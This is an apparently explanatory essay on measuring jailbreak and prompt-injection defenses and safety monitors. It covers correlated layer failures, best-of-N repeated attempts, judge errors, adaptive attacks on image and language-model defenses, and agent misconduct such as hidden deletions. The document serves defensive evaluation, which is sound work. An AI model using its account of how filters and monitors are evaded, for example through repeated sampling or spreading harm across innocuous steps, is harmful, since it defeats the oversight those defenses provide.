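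Prompt Guard's result also conflicts with other measurements. Wang and colleagues found that it raised few false alarms and let 94% of TAP attacks through on Llama 3 8B, while Xin and colleagues found that it let 0% through on Llama 3.1 8B. Different prompts can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Prompt Guard sorts text into benign, injection and jailbreak, and the "injection" label suits third-party material, where any instruction is suspicious. If Xin and colleagues counted that label as a detection on a user's own request, Prompt Guard would flag nearly every request. This is a guess, but it would make the disagreement a coverage error, because a label meant for one row of the table was applied to another.

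The pass rate is not an attack success rate (ASR), because it includes attacks that the model refused. One attack on Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 0%, yet 27% of its prompts passed OpenAI's filter. The ASR of the whole system can be no higher than either the pass rate or the bare model's ASR. For TAP on Vicuna-7B behind LlamaGuard, the system's ASR is therefore at most 10%, compared with 88% for the bare model.

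So testing the bare model greatly overstated the risk that these particular attacks posed to a filtered product. This doesn't show that filtered products are safe, because the attackers had aimed at the models and mostly made no effort to evade filters. Xin and colleagues observed that attacks with more natural wording lasted longer against some filters, and an attacker who knows about the filter has good reason to write that way.

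### Why the failure rates of layers do not multiply

Defense in depth means stacking several protections so that one can fail safely. It has long been used in fields such as nuclear power, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Developers who haven't tested a whole system may be tempted to calculate its failure rate from its layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the calculation for layers that fail independently. The chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their individual chances of missing it, so two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

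Independence is a strong assumption. For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate at which both fail:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is 0, the chance that both layers fail is p₁p₂. If ρ is 1 and each layer fails 10% of the time, both fail together 10% of the time, so the second layer adds no protection.

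Yang measured this on 560 agent actions that a gate should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with the set of text-matching rules worked better. The rules missed 13.4% alone, and the rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%, although that is only seven actions. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. Any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus a judge to about 1.8 to 2.1.

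The near-independence of rules and judges does not always hold. On a collection of actions the rules had not been written for, the rules missed 52.9%, and their pairings with judges fell to about midway between independence and complete overlap.

Judges may fail on the same actions because they share blind spots, or because some actions are hard for anyone to recognize as harmful. Yang could not separate these explanations, since difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured it. Either way, a layer's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses) but caught nothing that a trio of judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, caught two or three actions that each trio had missed.

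Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people tend to conflate: whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past each of two defenses with a prompt tailored to each, whether a single prompt can get past both, and what the attacker can achieve against the assembled system. Answering one does not answer the others. A guard model may still flag a prompt that reads smoothly enough to pass a perplexity filter, so two defenses that are each easy to beat may be hard to beat at once. But the layers may also interfere with each other, since some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it.

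For a seven-layer system, estimates based on the separate layers were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell. False alarms also accumulated across the layers, and the full system refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with an estimated 60%.

Stacking defenses is still worthwhile when a new layer catches attacks that the others miss. But a vendor who multiplies three layers' miss rates and advertises the result has not measured the miss rate of the whole system, so a comparison table should list that figure as "claimed but untested".

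### Monitors whose adversary is the model

Some monitors are meant to catch misconduct by the AI system itself, such as an agent deleting data nobody asked it to delete or hiding what it has done. Their miss rates are barely comparable with those of jailbreak filters, even when the figures are close. For example, Yang's judges missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and LlamaGuard missed 10% of TAP attacks on Vicuna-7B.

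Part of the difference is where the test cases come from. People write many jailbreaks, so testers can collect real ones. Testers have far fewer natural examples of serious misconduct by a model, so they usually have to write examples or provoke the misconduct. The harmful actions in Yang's cases were all written for testing. Nobody knows how closely such examples resemble what a misbehaving model would do, and an invented example can be too easy to detect. In 126 of Yang's 560 cases, the description contained a word that gave the threat away, so Yang hid the descriptions from the judges.

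The adversary's position also differs. A user on the outside sees the chatbot's replies and can try again, whereas a model works inside the system, may have information about the monitor, and may have many steps in which to do harm. It may need only one destructive command, or it may spread the harm over a hundred steps that each look ordinary. A miss rate per action doesn't measure how often a whole plan would succeed, and multiplying it over the steps would again wrongly assume that misses are independent.

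Monitors can also refer a case to a person, an option jailbreak filters usually lack. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Those referrals are catches if someone is available to review them, but otherwise the actions may go ahead. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches, and each time, counting them as catches favored the judge that referred the most cases.

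A monitor's detection rate should be compared with that of another monitor tested on the same actions and with the same rule for referrals. Ranking it against jailbreak filters would favor whichever defense was tested on easier examples.

### Comparing defenses with unequal coverage

The most cautious way to handle uneven coverage is to compare defenses only on attacks that all of them claim to stop. This is fair for those attacks, but there may be very few of them or, as with the three defenses in the coverage table, none. It also favors a narrow defense that is good at the shared attacks, because it ignores everything else a broader defense does.

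Penalizing gaps solves that problem by treating every missing cell as a failure, which also gives vendors a reason to publish more tests. But the score depends on how finely someone divides the rows. The Cognitive Firewall covers two of the six rows above, and splitting "several turns" into three named attacks would raise that to four of eight with no change in the product. The penalty is also unfair to a defense that never claimed to stop the attacks in a missing row. A better rule is to penalize only cells marked "claimed but untested" by assigning them the ASR of the undefended system, so that a defense gets no credit for a claim without evidence.

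Weighting attacks by how often a customer expects to face them comes closest to measuring what the customer wants to know. In the TeleAI-Safety results, for instance, the perplexity filter beats Prompt Guard if Random Search makes up more than about 48% of a mix of Random Search and RENE. Weights drawn from recent traffic suit careless or casual misuse, where people don't adapt to the defense. But a determined attacker will look for an attack that works, so the defense's worst result then matters more than its average.

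Evaluators can also decline to rank defenses at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and did not pool results across incompatible outcomes. Its audit of ten models kept capability, robustness and disclosure separate instead of merging them into one safety score. This avoids false precision, but buyers still have to choose a product and will probably rely on the vendor's own number.

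Evaluators can rank defenses within a row of the coverage table when the defenses faced the same attack under the same conditions. Across rows, it makes more sense to look for the combination of defenses that leaves the fewest serious gaps, and the table is more useful for that than any score.

Developers of narrow defenses have good reason to want them judged only on the attacks they are meant to stop. A narrow defense can be stronger because it doesn't have to recognize an attack. In *The Framing Gap*, a list of approved destinations closed a data leak that SecAlign, a published defense against prompt injection, left open. The same list would score zero on a jailbreak benchmark. A ranking that rewards breadth would place it below a filter that stops some attacks of every kind, and a customer with the data leak who relied on that ranking would be worse off.

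One objection to judging a defense only on the attacks it claims to stop is that buyers will treat a narrow defense as a broad one, whatever the documentation says. Product names make this more likely. Guida and colleagues' Cognitive Firewall guards a chatbot against its users, and they note that another system with the same name, by Lan and Kaul, guards browser agents against planted instructions. A manager who has approved "the Cognitive Firewall" could easily believe that the company has both kinds of protection. This is a good reason to print the scope in the same sentence as the score, but not to mark the defense down for attacks it never claimed to stop. An evaluator could write, for example, "2% of jailbreaks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions succeeded; planted instructions are out of scope".

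## Making attack success rates measure the same thing

Two defenses can face the same kind of attack and still have attack success rates (ASRs) that measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by comparing an ASR to the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors use that rate mainly to estimate what will happen to future patients. An ASR is likewise an estimate of the underlying probability, called α below, that an attack goal will be achieved.

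Three choices define the true attack success rate, α. The success criteria state which responses count as a failure of the defense. The goal distribution is the population of forbidden requests that the test requests are meant to represent. The attack conditions are the rest of the threat model, including the number of tries. Testers never observe α directly, so they estimate it using a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of requests in place of the goal distribution. The judge may not match the criteria, and the list may not represent the distribution.

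Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two ASRs can be compared if they meet two conditions. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own probability. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

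Running the same procedure on both systems is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a valid comparison. For example, if a public test set has leaked into one system's training data, the same test measures different things for the two systems. Conversely, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech.

### One try against 392

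Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their new jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG. On Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from Meta, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

The two methods got very different numbers of chances to succeed on each request. GCG spent 500 steps searching for text to add to the request, then got one reply. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per request, 8 under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring model selected the most promising reply, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted that reply.

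The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds on a given goal, and suppose that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. So:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack works on 1% of tries (p = 0.01) and gets 392 tries (K = 392), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The same attack would therefore have an ASR of 1% under the rule for GCG and about 98% under the rule for Generation Exploitation, so the reported gap between the two methods doesn't show which is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, in which GCG would also count as successful if any of 392 texts from its search worked.

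They also tested how much of the high ASR came from the settings and how much from the number of tries, by sampling 49 replies per request under each setting on two Llama 2 models. The single-try ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. This barely changed the average single-try ASR, but even a small chance per try often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

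Repeating a request is therefore a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak and reached an ASR of 0.83. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 on that model with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova's repeats ran at a temperature (the main randomness setting) of 2.0, twice the highest value in Huang's paper.

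In a newer experiment, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. No request succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, half succeeded according to the strictest of three judges, and about 42% did in an informal check by hand. Llama 2 is old and small, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but the formula applies to any model whose replies vary. A vendor that tests its filter with one try per goal will report a lower ASR than a rival that allows 100, even if the filters are identical.

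### Averages and other ways to count tries

The formula holds for one goal at a time, so using it with an average over several goals can be misleading. Suppose the single-try ASR, averaged over 100 goals, is 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries at each goal will achieve about 98 of them. If one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the same number of tries will achieve only one.

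Real attacks fall between these extremes, and their ranking can reverse as the number of tries grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that randomly alters letters with one that uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the random attack did worse on the first try but better by the fifteenth. The ranking of two defenses could reverse in the same way, so it helps to publish the ASR at several numbers of tries.

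Extrapolating from a few tries can also underestimate the ASR after many. Feng and colleagues estimated each goal's chance of success from 100 tries and used the formula to predict the ASR after 1,000. The predictions were never too high, and on average they were 12 percentage points too low. In one case the predicted ASR was 77% and the actual ASR was 93%. The method assigns a zero chance to any goal with no success in 100 tries, but a goal with a 1-in-500 chance per try will usually have no success in 100 tries and at least one in 1,000. Fitting a smooth distribution of chances across all the goals cut the average error to 1.7 percentage points.

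Researchers also use the name ASR for quantities that differ by more than the number of tries. Here is what three counting rules give if every goal has a 50% chance per try and gets five tries:

| A goal counts as achieved if | ASR |
|---|---|
| The first try succeeds | 50% |
| At least one of five tries succeeds | 97% |
| All five tries succeed | 3% |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest rule, p^K, because it studies attacks that work reliably. That rule suits a study of attacks, but it would make a defense look stronger than it is, since a criminal may need only one answer.

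When an attack comes in several versions, some researchers report the ASR of the best single version, and others count every goal that at least one version achieves. If one version works on half of the goals and a second works on the other half, the first rule gives 50% and the second gives 100%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this kind of gap for two families of attack, where other versions succeeded on requests that the best version failed on. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, published papers use the label "Top-1" for both rules.

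The way tries are organized matters too. In tests on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on repeated rewriting beat one based on a fictional scenario by 64% to 32%. They then allowed each attack up to five replies per goal, which meant more replies for the fictional scenario and fewer for rewriting. The fictional scenario now won by 66% to 16%. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points in the change, so the number of replies can't account for the whole reversal. (Attacks with the same number of tries can also cost very different amounts of computing.)

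### Errors by the judge

The choice of judge can matter even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues applied three automatic judges to attacks that translate requests into less common languages. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 2.7%. These attacks ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

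Chouldechova and colleagues use a simple formula for the effect of such errors. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. (This differs from a filter's false positive rate, which concerns harmless requests.) Of all attacks, a share α truly succeed, and the judge counts TPR × α of them. The other 1 − α fail, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives:

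expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two equally safe systems can therefore get different scores from the same judge:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge gives system A an attack success rate of 0.46, with 0.38 from true successes and 0.08 from failures it counted as successes. It gives system B a rate of 0.60, with 0.45 from true successes and 0.15 from failures. System B looks 14 points less safe, and a reader who checked only the judge's accuracy would see nothing wrong.

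Judges treat systems differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this error on other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge would have changed which model a buyer picked.

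False positives distort ASR most when a defense is strong, because nearly all the attacks fail and the judge can miscount each failure as a success. With a judge whose TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.05, the expected ASR is about 5.9% if 1% of attacks truly succeed and about 5.1% if 0.1% do. A tenfold difference in true success rates becomes a gap of less than one percentage point, and most of the recorded successes are errors.

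If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the two error rates from a human-labeled sample. They also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test and the labeled sample. The correction can be large. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, the expected measured ASR is 30% even if no attack succeeded.

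The labeled sample has to come from the system under test. Suppose a tester measures the judge's error rates on system A and uses them to correct the result for system B. The corrected rate for B is (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16), or about 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this in a test of two models on biology exam questions, where one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 on one model's answers and by only 0.09 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong one. The test didn't involve attacks, but two defenses that refuse in different styles could easily cause the same problem.

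False positives inflate ASR more when an attack gets repeated tries. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks, independently each time, then a system that never gives a harmful answer will still be scored as failing on 98% of goals after 392 tries per goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared automatic judges with human labels on replies from four open models, reports signs of this effect. In one comparison, an attack that samples a very large number of replies had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest afterward.

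The same paper concludes that judges do little better than chance on attacked models. This probably understates their accuracy over a whole test, because people labeled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for its labeled samples, so its exact percentages may be unreliable. Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model, which is the most important finding for comparisons. On plain requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

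A tester can deal with most of this by having people label some replies from each defense, including replies the judge marked as failures, and publishing the judge's true and false positive rates for each defense. Taking a vote among several judges helps less, because judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Harmless requests and useless answers

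If a test's "harmful" requests are harmless, its results are misleading even with a perfect judge. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the overall rate at which models complied on the first attempt ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many didn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One in the adult category asked for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy at the time if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden, and truthfully answering "yes" is not the same as doing it. Chu and colleagues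 had nevertheless concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in the political activities category.

Invalid requests make defenses that block too much look better. Suppose 20 of 100 test requests are in fact harmless. One filter stops all 80 real attacks and lets the 20 harmless requests through, so its ASR is 20%. Another misses 10 real attacks and blocks all 20 harmless requests, so its ASR is only 10% even though it is the worse filter. Reading a random sample of the requests before looking at the results is an easy way to catch this.

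ASRs for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because test makers rarely check that requests in different categories are equally hard to get past a defense. If an ASR is higher for crime than for hate speech, the defense may be weaker on crime, or the crime requests in the test may be easier to get past it.

A response can also count as a success and be of no use to the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 replies from Vicuna to the translation attacks and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would accept every one of them. Their most demanding judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, which rate an answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is:

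score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

A refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, which just misses the cutoff that Nguyen and colleagues used. Other researchers deliberately count useless answers as successful attacks. The human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never work. The first definition is closer to measuring the harm done, and the second to measuring the failure of the model's training. Both are defensible, but an ASR based on one can't be compared with an ASR based on the other.

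Complicated jailbreaks distract weaker models and make their answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax, but defenders can't count on this with stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the effect at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%, and the strongest jailbreak lowered its score by about 2%. Losses were generally larger on questions that took more reasoning.

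Multiple-choice questions are a rough substitute for real misuse, which may involve long, multi-step tasks. In a preliminary test of one such task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals performed 40% worse on average under some of the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on a large loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe. A judge should check whether each answer is useful, and a vendor shouldn't discount its ASR by assuming that most answers aren't useful.

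### Small samples and related attacks

A vendor may report that none of 600 attacks succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, show how to calculate a limit. They had medical trials in mind, in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If the true rate is u, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − u)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

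u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 trials, the upper limit u is about 0.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. At that limit, a service that receives 100,000 such attacks a month could see about 500 successes without contradicting the vendor's result. The limit also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge recognizes only 76% of true successes, the limit rises to about 0.66%.

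Most attack sets break the assumption of independence. Testers often produce many variants of a few attacks by changing the wording or topic. Suppose the 600 attacks are 30 basic attacks in 20 versions each, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5% instead of 0.5%. Real variants usually don't all succeed or fail together, so the true limit would lie between these two figures.

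*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to adjust for related items by treating each group as a cluster. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment tripled the standard error, the usual measure of how far a result might be off by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another method on paraphrases of the same question. It redraws whole groups at random many times and measures how much the result varies. Either way, a vendor needs to publish the number of distinct attacks as well as the total.

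Comparisons become more precise when both defenses face the same goals. Here is an invented test with 200 goals:

| | Defense B held | Defense B failed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A held | 168 | 12 |
| Defense A failed | 2 | 18 |

Defenses A and B were tested on the same 200 goals. A failed on 20 and B on 30, so their ASRs are 10% and 15%. The defenses had the same result on 186 goals, and A did better on 12 of the other 14. Because the 186 shared results don't add to the uncertainty about which defense is better, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of only about 3.6 points either way. That is small enough to conclude that A did better on goals of this kind. If each defense had been tested on a separate set of 200 goals, the margin would be about 6.5 points, and chance could explain the difference.

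Miller calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it requires no extra testing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing results and averaging over several answers per question can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Pairing requires the result for every goal, but vendors usually publish only totals. The attacks can be worded differently as long as the goals match, since an attacker who adapts will word the same request differently for each defense.

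*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends stating an explicit statistical model of the test. Such a model can estimate how difficult each item is, which helps to distinguish a strong defense from one tested on goals that were easy to defend against.

### When a single success is enough

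One objection is that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, was never meant to produce a rate. Many red teams stop once they have found one convincing failure and shown it to the developer. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their argument doesn't apply to such work, which can uncover problems nobody had thought to measure.

A single successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that allows no exceptions. If a developer says that no universal jailbreak exists for its model, one working example disproves the claim, whether the red team needed 10 tries or 10,000. A single success may also be enough to delay a release when one failure would be intolerable, as with an agent that can move a hospital's patient records. Because the finding rests on one case, the red team still has to confirm by hand that the request was forbidden and that the response meets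 the success criteria.

You can't rank two defenses from a single successful attack. If a red team breaks defense A but not defense B, B may be stronger, or the team may have spent less time on it. If the team breaks each defense once, it can't tell whether one fails once in 10 tries and the other once in 10,000. Repeating a successful attack after a repair shows whether that attack still works. To find out whether the system is safer overall, the developer needs to compare the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair, using the same goals, number of tries and judging standard.

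## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defense

A comparison of two defenses can mislead even when both face the same goals, number of tries and judge, because the attacks may be better suited to breaking one defense than the other. A filter that stops every attack in a test may be strong, or the test may not have included an attack designed to beat it. Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years before chatbots were common, and most current rules for testing defenses come from their work.

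### Broken defenses for image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause a machine learning system to make a mistake. In a typical case, changes too small for a person to notice make a classifier label a photo of a truck as a frog. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would push the classifier toward the wrong answer. The attacker adjusts the pixels slightly in those directions, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

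By 2017, attempts to classify altered images correctly had mostly failed, so researchers tried to detect the images instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an informed attacker succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more.

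Carlini and Wagner could easily have missed the weakness of another detector, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers vary. Their first tailored attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to a badly chosen objective, rewrote it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defense. (It was still the best of the ten. On color photos the attack needed changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.)

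A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many defenses looked strong at first. They studied nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers expected them to withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found ways around this, such as averaging the gradient over many random draws when a defense was randomized. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

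Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, stores each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros, which has no usable gradient. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples. The combination kept 80% accuracy under their own attack, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. Under the new attack, the combination's accuracy fell to 30%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the classifier weaker than adversarial training alone. The developers' results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because images altered to fool a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should have done at least that well.

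Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned these lessons into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that developers had tested almost none of their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to break all 13 of the recent defenses they examined, and most of the 13 added no protection. The developers had often reused attacks that beat earlier defenses without adapting them to the new defenses. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defense of the time would have failed. But the developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group didn't reply.

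### Why image researchers could share a benchmark

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, and one of the four works without gradients. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack in *RobustBench* (2020).

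A leaderboard needs a fixed definition of what the attacker may do, and for images there is a simple one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photos, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The score follows from that:

robust accuracy = images that no permitted change gets misclassified ÷ all images

Testers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they count the images on which all their attacks failed. This count is an upper limit on how many images withstand every permitted change, and a better attack can lower it.

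This limit on the size of the change gives every attacker the same power. Testers also don't need a judge, because a change that small doesn't alter what the image shows. If the image shows a truck, any answer other than "truck" is an error. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged results across attacks instead of taking the worst one, and it tested defenses under threat models that their developers hadn't trained them for.

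Croce and colleagues also excluded three kinds of defense that a standard attack can't test reliably: those that have no usable gradient, act randomly, or run their own optimization on each image. For the rest, AutoAttack was hard to improve on. The top entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best attack known. The software flags results that may be unreliable. Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score as well. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack's success doesn't contradict that, since RobustBench left out the defenses most likely to need a tailored attack.

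Researchers still use RobustBench and AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack. Robustness to adversarial examples remains an unsolved problem. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up under adaptive attack, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

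Text has no equivalent of the 8-step limit. An attacker can reword a request completely and still ask for the same thing, and someone then has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a language model. This makes gradient attacks, which work well on images, unreliable on text, where skilled people often do better.

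### Rules for adaptive testing

The rules for attacking a defense also apply to language models, although the pixel limit doesn't. The checklist and related studies support five of these rules.

- Assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have followed this principle since the nineteenth century. A developer may still keep something like a password secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.
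- Attack the whole defense. If a filter guards a model, a single input has to pass the filter and also make the model misbehave.
- Tune the attack. The default settings of a published attack suit the defenses that existed when someone wrote it. One check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early.
- Try several kinds of attack, including at least one that doesn't use gradients. Two nearly identical attacks add little. A goal counts as achieved if any of the attacks achieves it.
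- Report the attempts that failed, with their settings. Tramèr and colleagues complained that papers usually show only the final, successful attack, which doesn't help the next tester to find one. For a defense that nobody has broken, the failed attempts are also the main evidence of its strength, because no experiment can show that every possible attack fails.

Carlini and colleagues also say that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model doesn't count as breaking it. When a later study does break a defense, they say comparisons should use the new figure, so a defense that claimed 99% accuracy and fell to 80% should be listed at 80%. They also warn against following the checklist mechanically, since a useless defense could satisfy every item.

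### Twelve defenses for language models

Most developers of language-model defenses did not follow these rules. They tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a generic attack with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and 11 co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers ten years earlier.

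"The Attacker Moves Second" tested attacks on 12 defenses, which used prompting, training, filters or, in two cases, something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One of those two, DataSentinel, asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it. The other, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material it read must have prompted that action.

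The attacks came from four methods, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The first uses gradients. The second trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack gets further. The third is an automated search in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

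| Type | Defense | What the attacker wanted | ASR of the best automated attack |
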